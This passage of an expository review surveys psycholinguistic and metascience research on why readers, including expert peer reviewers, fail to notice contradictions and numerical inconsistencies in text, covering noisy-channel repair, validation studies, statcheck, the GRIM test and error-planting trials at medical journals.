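The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it sounds. A clear response in one condition and none in the other doesn't establish that the two conditions differ, and the direct comparison fell just short of significance (p = 0.067). The mismatch also produced a small N400 overall, which didn't vary with the focus, so readers probably registered something about the verb form even outside the focus. A more obvious error, the word order "the angry rather guests", produced a P600 in both positions, so lack of focus may hide a subtle error but didn't hide this one.

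Brain recordings also provide evidence about the misread passives. Van Herten and colleagues gave people sentences in which a fox shot a poacher. Such an odd event should produce an N400, but they found a P600 instead. They interpreted this to mean that readers first arrived at the sensible meaning, in which the poacher shot the fox, and then detected that the grammar didn't match it.

### The noisy channel

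Replacing an odd meaning with a sensible one is not necessarily careless, because people make slips. Ferreira and Patson give the example "I left the briefcase in my cigar". A listener who understands that the cigar is in the briefcase has understood the speaker better than one who takes the words literally.

The noisy-channel account builds on this. Readers treat the words in front of them as a possibly damaged copy of what the writer meant, and infer the most probable original. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* (2025) expresses the inference with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Applied to meanings, it is:

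P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

The left side is the probability that the writer had a certain meaning in mind, given the words on the page. It is proportional (∝) to the product of two probabilities. The prior, P(meaning), is how likely anyone was to want to express that meaning, before considering the words. The likelihood, P(words | meaning), is how often a writer with that meaning in mind would produce exactly these words.

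Suppose a reader sees the sentence "The dog was bitten by the man." Suppose also that 999 out of 1,000 writers who report a bite between a man and a dog mean that the dog bit the man, and that, whichever meaning they intend, 1 percent of writers swap the two nouns by mistake.

| | The dog bit the man | The man bit the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Likelihood of these words | 0.01 | 0.99 |
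| Product | 0.00999 | 0.00099 |
| Share of the total | 91% | 9% |

The reader should be 91 percent sure that the writer meant the opposite of the sentence's literal meaning. The wording is 99 times as likely if the writer meant the literal meaning, but the plausible meaning was 999 times as likely as the literal one before the reader saw the sentence.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of slips. If only one writer in 1,000 swaps the nouns, the two products are equal and the reader has no reason to prefer either meaning. Roughly, the repaired meaning is more probable when the literal one is rarer than the slip that would have produced the sentence.

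If readers infer meanings in this way, they should rely more on their expectations when the signal is poor. Van Os, Kray and Demberg (2022) tested this with speech in *Rational speech comprehension*. Participants saw the context of a sentence on a screen, then tried to recognize a spoken word from it, with or without background noise. They relied more on the context when the word was harder to hear, and misleading context led them to the wrong word. Printed words are easy to make out, so in text the noise has to come from mistakes by the writer or the reader.

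Such repair could hide a contradiction completely. Suppose the clinic's report states on its first page that waiting times fell from 30 days to 24, but later mentions "the rise in waiting times". By then the reader has good reason to think that waiting times fell, so "rise" looks like a slip for "fall". The reader corrects it, perhaps without noticing, and sees no contradiction. If the mistake was on the first page, the reader has changed the true statement to match the false one.

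This extends the account, which is usually tested on single sentences. For example, people often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. The account also implies that a reader who trusts a text to be carefully edited should expect few slips in it and so take its odd statements more literally. Polished writing should therefore make readers less likely to repair sentences in this way, even if it encourages shallow reading in other ways.

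People do repair faulty sentences without complaint. Frazier and Clifton (2015) used the example "A passerby rescued a child from almost being run over by a bus". Taken literally, the passerby saved the child from a near miss. Frazier and Clifton argue that people who accept such sentences have analysed them, recognized a common kind of mistake and worked out what the speaker meant. With another type of sentence, people read more slowly when they accepted the faulty wording, which looks more like extra work than neglect.

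### Is "good enough" too vague?

Koornneef and Reuland (2016), in *On the Shallow Processing (Dis)Advantage*, object that nobody has defined "good enough". If a listener takes "The boy is pushed by the girl" to mean that the boy pushed the girl, they write, that interpretation is "not good at all". They also doubt that such errors require special shortcuts. A listener who loses track of "is" and "by" is left with "boy", "push" and "girl", and the ordinary rules of grammar then make the boy the one who pushes.

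Koornneef and Reuland's other main objection is to the good-enough approach's assumption that shortcuts take less effort than grammar. They argue that when readers can use either grammar or more general knowledge to work out whom a pronoun refers to, grammar takes less effort and readers prefer it.

Supporters can answer the first objection by pointing to the task. A listener who only has to nod at the right moment can mix up the boy and the girl without consequence. To explain the process more precisely, Karimi and Ferreira (2016) propose that readers seek a stable interpretation, often reach one sooner through shortcuts than through a full grammatical analysis, and keep it until something disturbs it. If so, a locally fluent contradiction would be hard to notice because neither sentence is disturbing on its own. But Karimi and Ferreira concede that it is unclear what the shortcuts are,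 and they still assume that shortcuts take less effort.

Frances's review shows that little of the published support comes from actual tests. She found 531 works that cited the 2002 paper, but most mentioned the idea in passing or used it to explain a result after the fact. Only 21 tested it directly on healthy adults, though her search would have missed any test that didn't cite the paper. In her judgement, the best-supported claims are that people leave some ambiguities unresolved and that the task affects how deeply they read, though the results on both are mixed. The evidence on shortcuts is weaker, except for the shortcut of assuming that the first noun is the doer.

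Frances also considers the good-enough approach, as it stands, too vague to be falsifiable. If people read more deeply than expected, a supporter can always say that the task must have required it. In a study of Hebrew by Keshev and Meltzer-Asscher (2021), for example, readers overlooked a mismatch between subject and verb when the correct analysis was a rare type of sentence, but not when it was a common one. Keshev and Meltzer-Asscher took this as evidence against good-enough processing, because readers seemed to be weighing probabilities. Frances replies that a preference for common sentence types could itself be a shortcut, which would make the same result evidence for good-enough processing.

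Frances regards good-enough processing as a guiding principle rather than a theory. It describes many real errors, but it doesn't specify how a reader decides that an interpretation is good enough, or what would make the reader look again.

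## Why do readers miss contradictions between sentences?

Good-enough processing may explain how someone misreads a single sentence, but readers can find a contradiction between sentences only if they compare them. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) tested whether readers make this comparison when it is easy, by putting the contradictory statements in the last two sentences of a short text. The 94 students knew they had to look for contradictions, and an experimenter had read them a practice text and pointed out two examples.

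Each student read three texts, two of which contained a contradiction. They read at their own pace and could look back at any part of the text. A contradiction counted as found only if the student wrote down the numbers of both sentences and explained the conflict. After each text, the students rated how well they had understood it, from 1 (very little) to 4 (very well).

In one of the texts, about American politics, the second-to-last sentence reported unexplained swings in party support and frequent changes in the candidates people preferred. The last sentence offered an explanation for "this stability" in voters' opinions.

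### The illusion of knowing

Half of the students read only the final paragraph of each text, and the other half read two introductory paragraphs first. Glenberg and colleagues also varied the form of the last sentence. They presented the contradictory point either as given, something the reader already knew about ("this stability"), or as new, in a conclusion at the end of the sentence ("thus stabilizing political opinions").

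| Length of text | Contradictory point | Students who missed it (of 47) | Missed it and rated their understanding 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Given | 5 (11%) | 3 (6%) |
| One paragraph | New | 15 (32%) | 7 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs | Given | 17 (36%) | 11 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs | New | 29 (62%) | 24 (51%) |

The last column shows what Glenberg and colleagues call the illusion of knowing, in which readers miss a contradiction but are still confident that they understood the text. Students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the contradiction. In the hardest condition, 24 of the 29 students who missed it rated their confidence 3 or 4, as did 16 of the 18 who found it.

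The introductory paragraphs made the contradiction harder to find even though the conflicting sentences were still next to each other. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers connect each new sentence to something earlier in the text. A longer text offers more possible connections, and many of them don't reveal the conflict. On texts without a contradiction, the false-alarm rate rose from 17 percent for one paragraph to 30 percent for three, or from 15 to 19 percent counting only objections to the last two sentences. If the longer texts had made students more reluctant to call something a contradiction, false alarms should have fallen.

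The effect of sentence form has a similar explanation. When readers see "this stability", they look back to find out which stability the writer means, and they find swings in opinion instead. When the sentence is worded as a new conclusion, they have no reason to look back, so they add it to what they have read. The two versions also differed in other wording and in structure, so the phrase may not explain the whole effect.

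To explain why the students were so confident, Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume they understand a text until they run into a problem, such as an unfamiliar technical term. A contradiction they don't notice gives them no reason to doubt that they understand.

The team had already seen the illusion in two unpublished studies with a 1,600-word text about how people perceive the size of objects. A late passage contradicted a conclusion readers could draw from the earlier text. In the first study, 92 percent of the 24 students were fairly or very certain that they understood this passage. In the second, 95 percent were, and no one found the contradiction. The researchers interviewed these students afterwards and found that none had noticed it without saying so. But many had been unsure about the earlier passages, so some probably lacked the knowledge to see the conflict.

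### What readers remember

In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (Otero and Kintsch, 1992), many readers missed contradictions between two statements in a short paragraph. When asked to recall the paragraph later, these readers often remembered only one of the statements or neither. Others explained the contradiction away.

In a study by Linda Baker, students identified only 38 percent of the confusing points in six passages. Some said they had filled in a missing detail that resolved the problem, or had decided it was too trivial to bother with. Others had taken the passage to mean something different from what its writer intended. For example, if a clinic's report says that three patients waited six weeks, and this contradicts another sentence, a reader might suppose that they had been waiting for the hospital, not the clinic.

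### The construction-integration model

Otero and Kintsch simulated their results with the construction-integration model, a theory of reading that Walter Kintsch had published in 1988. Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, had already used it to explain how people recognize sentences from a text they have read. The model works like this:

1. The reader breaks the text down into simple statements. Each statement becomes a node in a network, along with related knowledge from memory.
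2. Links connect the nodes. Statements that support each other or share a topic have positive links, and statements that conflict have negative ones.
3. Each node has a level of activation, a number that represents how prominent the statement is in the reader's mind. Activation passes along the links, so positive links raise a neighbour's level and negative links lower it.
4. The process repeats, with the numbers rescaled each time to keep them from growing without limit, until they stop changing. The statements that are still highly active make up the reader's understanding of the text.

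The first two steps are construction and the last two are integration. In each round, before rescaling, the new activation of statement *i* is:

new aᵢ = aᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ

Here aᵢ is the current activation of statement *i*, and the sum adds the activation of every other statement *j*, each multiplied by the strength w of its link to statement *i*.

A simplified network for the clinic's report shows how a statement can disappear. It has a main idea (waiting times have improved), a claim that agrees with it (no patient waited more than four weeks) and a second claim that contradicts the first (three patients waited six weeks). All three start with a value of 1. The main idea is linked to each claim with a strength of 1, because all three are about waiting. The two claims are linked to each other with a strength of −0.5.

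In the first round, the main idea gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and each claim gets 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Rescaling the main idea to 1 leaves each claim at 0.5. After a few more rounds, both claims settle at 0.59, so the reader still has both in mind and can notice that they conflict.

Now suppose the reader gives the main idea too much weight, so that its link to the agreeing claim has a strength of 3. The negative link stays the same.

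| Weight on the main idea | Round | Main idea | Nobody waited over four weeks | Three patients waited six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | First | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary | Settled | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Exaggerated | First | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Exaggerated | Settled | 1 | 0.96 | 0.17 |

The main idea strengthens the claim that agrees with it, and that claim suppresses the other one. A reader would then probably remember that nobody waited long and forget the three patients, like the readers who recalled only one of the contradictory statements.

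Otero and Kintsch conclude that people who miss contradictions read normally, except that they give important statements too much weight. Some extra weight is a normal part of understanding a text, but these readers trust their overall interpretation or prior beliefs more than the sentence in front of them.

The simulation shows that this process could produce the results, but not that it did, because a researcher who can choose the weights can make a network fit many results. The recall test came after reading, so it can't show whether readers suppressed a statement or never took it in properly.

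### Readers slow down at contradictions

Other experiments suggest that readers do check sentences against each other. Psychologists use the term validation for checking new information against the earlier text and the reader's own knowledge. In a typical experiment, people press a key to see each new sentence of a story, and a computer records how long they spend on it. The story might introduce Mary as a vegetarian and later have her order a hamburger. People usually take longer to read the hamburger sentence than they do when nothing earlier conflicts with it.

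Van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek (2018), in *Validation*, used this method at Leiden University to compare conflicts with earlier text and conflicts with readers' knowledge. They gave 58 students 80 short texts on well-known historical topics. One text described the fundraising for the Statue of Liberty as either successful or close to failure, then stated that France did or did not deliver the statue to the United States. Students spent an average of 2.31 seconds on a sentence that didn't fit the earlier text and 2.12 seconds on one that did. They spent an average of 2.35 seconds on a historically false sentence and 2.09 seconds on a true one.

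The students also read the next sentence more slowly after a false sentence, but not after one that conflicted with the earlier text. The conflicts with the earlier text were weaker, though, because that text only made the later sentence unlikely, while the false sentences were plainly false.

Readers can slow down at a contradiction without noticing it. Baker and Anderson (1981), in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, measured both slowing and noticing in 90 students who read history passages on a computer. One passage described an economy marked by poverty, then listed its successful industries and flourishing farms. Another version described the textile industry as government-owned, although the previous sentence had described every industry as privately owned.

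Students spent longer on the inconsistent sentences and were more likely to look back. When the second sentence of a paragraph conflicted with the main point in the first, 31 percent immediately reread the first sentence, compared with 7.5 percent when there was no conflict. Later, the researchers showed the students the paragraphs again, told them that some contained inconsistencies and asked which sentence was wrong. The students still failed to identify about a third of the inconsistencies. Those who had slowed down at an inconsistent sentence were no more likely to identify it than those who hadn't.

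### Slowing down without noticing

*Text validation* (Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit, 2023) tested whether readers notice the conflicts that slow them down. In the first experiment, people read inconsistent sentences more slowly, as in earlier studies. In the second, participants judged whether the same kinds of sentences were consistent with the text, and they missed almost half of the inconsistencies.

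Frick and Schüler (2026) repeated the judgment task online in *Validation of illustrated texts*. In one of their stories, two elderly men, Henry and Arthur, watch people play a card game in the park. After several unrelated sentences, Arthur wants to go back to the chess game. In the consistent version, the men watch chess from the start, so the two versions differ by one word.

The 180 participants in the first experiment read 20 stories and judged every sentence after the first as consistent or inconsistent with everything before it. They missed 43 percent of the inconsistencies and wrongly objected to 4 percent of the consistent versions. Adding a picture of the card game made no reliable difference. Participants missed about 39 percent of the inconsistencies in the text in a further experiment with 276 people, and about 33 percent in another with 233.

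Few participants seem to have decided that the men in the park were playing both games. In a memory test at the end of the first experiment, people who had read inconsistent stories without the picture chose "both" only 12 percent of the time and the object from the earlier sentence, such as the card game, 66 percent of the time. The miss rate might be too high because participants got used to answering "consistent". Nearly every sentence was consistent, and seven of the 180 participants never gave the other answer.

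In their third experiment, Singer and colleagues tested whether readers had forgotten the earlier information or never learned it. They turned the sentences from the judgment task into direct questions. For the park story, such a question would be whether the men had been playing chess. If readers lacked this information, they should have answered wrongly more often after an inconsistent story than after a consistent one. But their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of story.

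Given this result, forgetting probably doesn't explain the misses in the second experiment. The participants seem to have had the information they needed but failed to compare it with the new sentence. However, people also learn what to check from a direct question, so the question makes the comparison easier as well as testing their memory.

Singer and colleagues add a stage to the construction-integration model to explain how readers can slow down at a contradiction and still miss it. They propose that in this stage, readers automatically check each new piece of information as they take it in. This check can detect a conflict and slow readers down without making them aware of the conflict.

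Frick and Schüler describe a similar account, the RI-Val model. New text brings related information to mind, the reader links the two, and a quick check compares them for overlap, much like the partial matching that explains the Moses illusion. Readers move on once the text makes enough sense to them, which may be before the check has finished, and these processes then continue in the background.

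Average reading times can't prove that people detect conflicts unconsciously, because the average would rise even if half of the readers noticed a contradiction and slowed down while the other half read on as usual. Baker and Anderson's results count against this explanation, since the students who slowed down were no better at identifying the inconsistencies later. Frick and Schüler cite research that found only a weak relationship between slowing down and explicitly identifying a conflict. Unconscious detection is therefore plausible, but stronger evidence would come from measuring both reading time and explicit identification for the same person at the same sentence.

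### Distance and memory load

In both accounts, the reader needs to have the two conflicting pieces of information in mind at about the same time to notice the contradiction. The same may be true of conflicts between a person's own beliefs. In two experiments with 500 and 274 people, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and her co-authors found that people could hold inconsistent beliefs. The results suggest that people make their beliefs consistent when the relevant beliefs come to mind together, not by checking every belief against all the others.

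Anything that keeps the earlier statement out of mind should then make a contradiction harder to detect. De Bruïne, Jolles and van den Broek (2021), in *Minding the load or loading the mind*, tested two such obstacles, a memory task and the distance between the contradictory statements. In one of their stories, Mia lives on the sixth floor and has no garden. She bakes cookies with a friend, and three sentences later the girls enjoy them in the garden.

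In the first experiment, 41 students read 64 such stories, and in half of them they also had to remember six digits that appeared between the sentences. Without the digits, they took 2.25 seconds to read the inconsistent sentence and 1.91 to read the consistent one. With the digits, they read both much more slowly (4.32 and 4.14 seconds), and the difference between the two could have been due to chance. They still answered 85 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 88 percent without the digits. So people can follow a story well enough to answer questions about it but hardly react to its contradictions.

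In the second experiment, with 161 people, the researchers put the sentence about Mia's home either directly before the one about the garden or four sentences before it. When readers had nothing else to remember, the contradiction slowed them by about 0.8 seconds at the short distance and 0.36 seconds at the longer one. When readers had to remember six letters, the slowdown was not clearly larger at the short distance. A third group only had to decide whether each letter rhymed with a Dutch word. At the short distance, the contradiction slowed this group more than it slowed the group that had to remember the letters, which suggests that remembering the letters interfered with noticing the contradiction more than the interruption did.

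The finding that the effect of distance depended on the memory task is tentative, because a stricter statistical analysis did not confirm it. But in both experiments, remembering digits or letters weakened readers' response to contradictions. Even if the first check is automatic, it seems to need some working memory, the small store that holds information while people use it.

Van Moort and colleagues found no relationship between students' working-memory scores and how much the students slowed down at conflicts with the text. The students may have differed too little in working memory for a relationship to appear. Having to remember six letters, by contrast, takes up much of anyone's capacity.

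The distance experiments measured only reading times, so they can't show how many more contradictions people would miss across several pages. They do suggest that even a gap of three sentences matters.

### Position in the sentence

Readers miss more false details in subordinate clauses than in main clauses, as the test with the passage about bloodletting showed. Baker and Wagner (1987), in *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, found the same with spoken sentences. The 32 students who judged the sentences true or false caught 89 percent of the false facts in main clauses and 81 percent of those in subordinate clauses. In the written test, about 90 percent of the time, people correctly recognized which false details they had read, wherever the details had appeared. They had evidently read the subordinate clauses but questioned them less.

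This seems to conflict with Glenberg's experiment, in which readers were better at catching a contradiction when the last sentence treated the contradictory claim as something they already knew. Baker and Wagner's explanation is that the two tasks required different checks. Their participants had to compare a statement with their own knowledge, and people question the less important parts of a sentence less closely. Glenberg's students had to compare two sentences, and the phrase "this stability" pointed them back to the earlier one. So a writer could hide a false claim by mentioning it in passing, but referring back to an earlier claim could expose a contradiction.

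Reading times give a different result. In Singer, Solar and Spear (2017), *Validating presupposed versus focused text information*, a story introduced a vehicle, such as a truck or a bus, and a character later said or thought something about a truck. Readers slowed down when the earlier vehicle had been a bus, by about the same amount whether the later sentence presented the truck as already known or as new information. This held for several grammatical constructions and distances between the two mentions. The position of a claim may therefore have little effect on the automatic check and more effect on whether readers notice the conflict, although the studies used different texts.

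### The reader's goal

Telling readers to look for contradictions doesn't necessarily help them find more. Baker and Anderson told half of their students to look for inconsistencies. These students read no more slowly, looked back no more often and identified no more inconsistencies than the others. All of the students expected questions about the passages, so even those who weren't told to look for inconsistencies may have been reading carefully.

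In the Leiden study of historical texts, students read more slowly when they had to write a summary of each text than when they had to write down something they already knew about the topic. The task did not change how much they slowed down at information that contradicted the text or their own knowledge.

A warning helped students notice an error in a study that Baker and Wagner describe, in which a passage called Ronald Reagan the governor of Montana. Only 24 percent noticed the mistake when asked to underline anything that was hard to understand, compared with 51 percent when told that some facts would conflict with what they already knew. Most could later name California as the correct state. The warning told students what kind of error to look for, while the original task had not asked them to look for errors at all. The mistake was factual, so the result may not apply to contradictions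 within a text.

Looking harder can also produce more false alarms. Baker and Anderson gave their paragraphs to another 36 students and asked them to explain any inconsistencies in writing. These students found about as many of the planted inconsistencies as the first group, but they recognized only 29 percent of the clean paragraphs as consistent, compared with about two-thirds in the main experiment. The groups came from different universities, so the written explanations may not be the only reason for the difference. Many of the false alarms concerned the students' own beliefs about history. For example, some objected to the claim that early Muslim society had serfs, although nothing else in the paragraph contradicted it.

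## How do inconsistent numbers get past expert readers?

Readers who know that Mary is a vegetarian tend to slow down when she orders a hamburger, because "hamburger" fits badly with what they have read. A wrong number rarely looks out of place like this. "42 percent" is as ordinary a phrase as "40 percent", and the reader has to do a calculation to find out which is right.

*Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of inconsistent numbers in published medical research. Most take only a few seconds to check.

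| Reported | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A blood value of 1.04 in the abstract, 1.16 in the results | Compare the two | They differ |
| Subgroups of 5, 5 and 6 patients, 15 in total | Add | 16 |
| 23 of 57 patients, or 42% | Divide | 40% |
| 31.2% of 200 patients | Work out what one patient is worth | Each patient is 0.5%, so 31.0% and 31.5% are possible but 31.2% is not |
| A median stay of 13 days, with a range of 14 to 444 | Compare the median with the range | The median can't be shorter than the shortest stay |

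A reader has to add up the three subgroups to see that they conflict with the total of 15. The accounts of validation described earlier assume that new text brings related information to mind, but a sum the reader hasn't worked out can't come to mind. The automatic check that slows people down at the hamburger therefore probably misses most faulty arithmetic. This is an inference, because the experiments behind those accounts used stories rather than sums. A rough sense of size may still help, since most people would notice if the three subgroups added up to 150 patients.

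### A trial report with 39 contradictions

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, the same research group (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) tested how many such errors readers find in a real paper. They chose a study of stem-cell treatment for heart failure that had passed peer review and a later re-examination by the journal. They knew of 37 contradictions in it, and their participants found two more.

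The 260 participants ranged from medical students to professors. The researchers asked them to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures, with no time limit. Participants found 4.7 percent of the 39 contradictions on average, and 62 percent found none. The best reader found 26.

Readers could have caught some of the errors with subtraction alone. One table gave the change in patients' oxygen uptake, from 1,546 to 1,539 millilitres a minute, as −29.3 instead of −7. Other figures implied that patients who had died came back for check-ups. None of the 260 noticed that the paper implied one patient had a heart-failure grade of −24.8, on a scale that starts at 1.

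Half the participants were medical students, which makes the result look slightly worse than it would for experts alone. The typical non-student also found nothing. Participants who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task found 11.5 percent.

People with practice at this kind of search do far better. In the study of 100 trial reports, three scientists with experience looking for such errors each read every report independently. They and a senior colleague then decided which objections were valid, and agreed on 479 contradictions. Based on the overlap between the three readers' lists, a reader found about 46 percent of these on average. But 62 percent of the contradictions were on only one reader's list, and the senior scientist added 33 that all three had missed.

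The scientists spent a median of 23 minutes on each report, and participants in the other study typically reported spending 20. That difference is too small to explain the gap between the two detection rates, although the rates aren't directly comparable, because the papers were different and a team can't count the errors that all its members miss.

### How many published papers contain such errors?

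Half of those 100 reports came from papers that journals later retracted, often for misconduct. The other 50 were ordinary trial reports from the same journals, and 24 of them contained at least one contradiction.

A computer program called statcheck has checked the p-values in far more psychology papers than any team could read. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Papers normally report the p-value with a test statistic, which measures how large an effect is compared with random variation, and the degrees of freedom, which depend mainly on the number of participants. These two numbers determine the p-value, so a paper that reports all three can contradict itself.

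Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe how statcheck works:

1. It converts the article to plain text.
2. It searches for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, such as "t(37) = −4.93, p < .001". Here 37 is the degrees of freedom and −4.93 the test statistic.
3. It calculates the p-value from those two numbers.
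4. It compares the answer with the p-value in the article and marks any mismatch as an inconsistency. If the mismatch turns a significant result into a nonsignificant one, or the reverse, it marks a gross inconsistency.

Statcheck has to allow for rounding. Suppose an article reports "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". A statistic of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of 0.055, which is above .05. But the 2.0 could be 2.05 rounded down, which gives a p-value of 0.0498. Since the report could be correct, statcheck doesn't flag it.

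Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight journals, and it could read 258,105 results in 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6 percent had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9 percent had a gross inconsistency. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*, which used a smaller set of articles, reported 63 and 20.5 percent.

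So many articles contain at least one inconsistency partly because each article reports many p-values. Only 9.7 percent of the individual p-values were inconsistent and 1.4 percent grossly so, but the typical article reported 11 p-values. If a writer misplaces one decimal point and prints a test statistic of 1.203 instead of 12.03, a correct p-value of less than 0.001 becomes a gross inconsistency.

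The program also makes mistakes. Nuijten and colleagues compared it with an earlier check by hand of 49 articles and found that it had read about two-thirds of the results. It called 7.2 percent of those inconsistent, compared with 4.3 percent by hand. Much of the difference came from articles that reported "p = .000". The program counts this as an error because a p-value can't be exactly zero, though most readers would take it as rounding. Some other cases were p-values that researchers had deliberately adjusted because they ran several tests. The two methods agreed closely on gross inconsistencies, at 1.0 and 0.9 percent, so the figure of roughly one article in eight is safer to rely on. The data end in 2013, and error rates had been stable or falling until then.

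Averages can be impossible too. Suppose 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of answers gives 3.47.

Nick Brown and James Heathers turned this reasoning into the GRIM test. With N people and one question, the possible means are 1/N apart. If each person's score is the average of L questions, the possible means are 1/(N × L) apart. For means reported to two decimals, the test works only when N × L is below 100, because at 100 or more every two-decimal figure is possible. Some wrong means pass by chance. With 20 people, about 20 percent of randomly chosen means would pass, and with 75 people about 75 percent would.

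Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. They could test 71, and 36 of these contained at least one impossible mean. They requested the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems and received enough information to check nine. All nine articles contained real errors, and three needed extensive corrections. Often the mean was right and the number of participants was wrong, for example because the researchers had excluded some people without saying so. In one case, a spreadsheet formula had included the wrong cells.

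### Errors planted in papers for peer review

All of these errors got through peer review, in which journals ask other researchers to assess a paper before publication. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, several medical journals planted errors in papers and sent the papers to their own reviewers.

The largest of these trials took place at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues altered three published papers so that each contained nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

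Two smaller experiments had similar results. William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers at an American journal of emergency medicine a made-up paper with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major ones. In an earlier trial at the *BMJ*, Fiona Godlee and colleagues planted eight errors in a paper. According to Richard Smith, the journal's former editor, no reviewer found more than five and quite a few found none.

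Training helped *BMJ* reviewers a little for a while. After reviewing a first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop and another received a self-teaching package. On the second paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors and the self-teaching group found 3.14, compared with 2.13 in the group without training. On the third paper, about six months later, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant. Most of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve.

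Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, reviewed 10 studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the overall quality of reviews, although the results varied a lot between trials.

These trials are weaker evidence about contradictions than they appear, because the *BMJ* errors were flaws of method. Reviewers most often found biased randomization, where something other than chance influences which patients get which treatment. A paper can describe a biased procedure consistently, so a reviewer has to know how a trial should work to object to it, and journals choose reviewers for that knowledge. Checking that 5, 5 and 6 make 16 takes no such knowledge, but the reviewer has to add up figures that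 nobody has questioned. The results in Baxt's paper did not support its conclusions, which is closer to a contradiction, and 68 percent of the reviewers failed to notice.

No trial of this kind has yet measured how often a journal's own reviewers catch arithmetic errors. The best evidence is from the stem-cell paper, where even the more experienced readers missed almost nine in ten contradictions.

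### Corrections in a newspaper

Newspapers also check articles before printing them, and their published corrections show which errors got through. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023, and found that 79 of them, about a third, concerned numbers.

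| Kind of error | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 29 | Capital of 30 million yen instead of 35 million |
| Wrong date | 24 | June 2020 instead of June 2021 |
| Wrong number of digits | 15 | 2 tons instead of 20,000 tons |
| Wrong unit or period | 11 | "Per barrel" instead of "per gallon" |

Unit errors are a separate class because the number itself can be correct. A barrel of oil holds 42 American gallons, so an editor who checks only the digits of a price can approve a figure that is wrong by a factor of 42. "Barrel" and "gallon" are close in meaning, as Moses and Noah are, so partial matching would make the swap hard to notice. Errors in the number of digits can be just as small on the page. Japanese has a single character for ten thousand, and leaving it out turns 20,000 tons into 2 tons.

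Iwamoto and colleagues believe such slips are typical of human writers. In 620 false answers from two collections used to test language models, they found only one error involving digits, units or mistyped Japanese characters. The answers came from older models, and the makers of one collection induced them deliberately, so current models may make different mistakes.

Many of the newspaper's errors, such as the 30 million yen in capital, were probably factual errors rather than internal contradictions. Corrections also leave out errors that nobody reported. The same limits apply to medical journals. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* found published corrections for 24 of 127 trial articles. One article had given a study's length as 158 weeks instead of 216.

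### Why don't experts check the sums?

Experts can subtract 1,546 from 1,539, so lack of ability can't be why they miss such errors. More likely, they miss them because they don't see checking numbers as their job, checking takes too long, and they trust the authors. The studies did not vary these factors separately, so the evidence for each is indirect.

The strongest evidence is for the first explanation. When Cole's team asked readers of the stem-cell paper what they had been doing, many said they had been looking for possible conclusions or comparing the two groups of patients. Only 30 percent described searching for contradictions in both of the first two tables, although that was the task. This explanation also fits the contradiction they noticed most often. The paper called the two groups comparable, but their hearts had pumped with clearly different strength before treatment. Anyone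 who compares the groups to judge the treatment is likely to come across that difference, but 82 percent of the readers still missed it.

According to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, most journals don't tell reviewers what they expect from them. Cole and colleagues suspect that editors count on readers to check for contradictions, while readers assume editors have already checked.

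Reviewers may also stop looking for errors once they have found enough to reject a paper. One of the reviewers in the *BMJ*'s eight-error experiment described doing this in a letter to Times Higher Education. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. This reviewer's count of three out of eight is therefore a poor measure of how many errors they could have found. But stopping early can't explain most of the misses. In the larger trial, reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who recommended it.

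Lack of time is a common explanation. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on errors in published statistics, argues that reviewers seldom have the data behind a paper and wouldn't realistically have time to check the analysis if they did. This explains errors that only the data would reveal better than it explains contradictions, which reviewers could find from the figures in the paper. Readers of the stem-cell paper who spent longer on it did find more, but the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 would be perfect).

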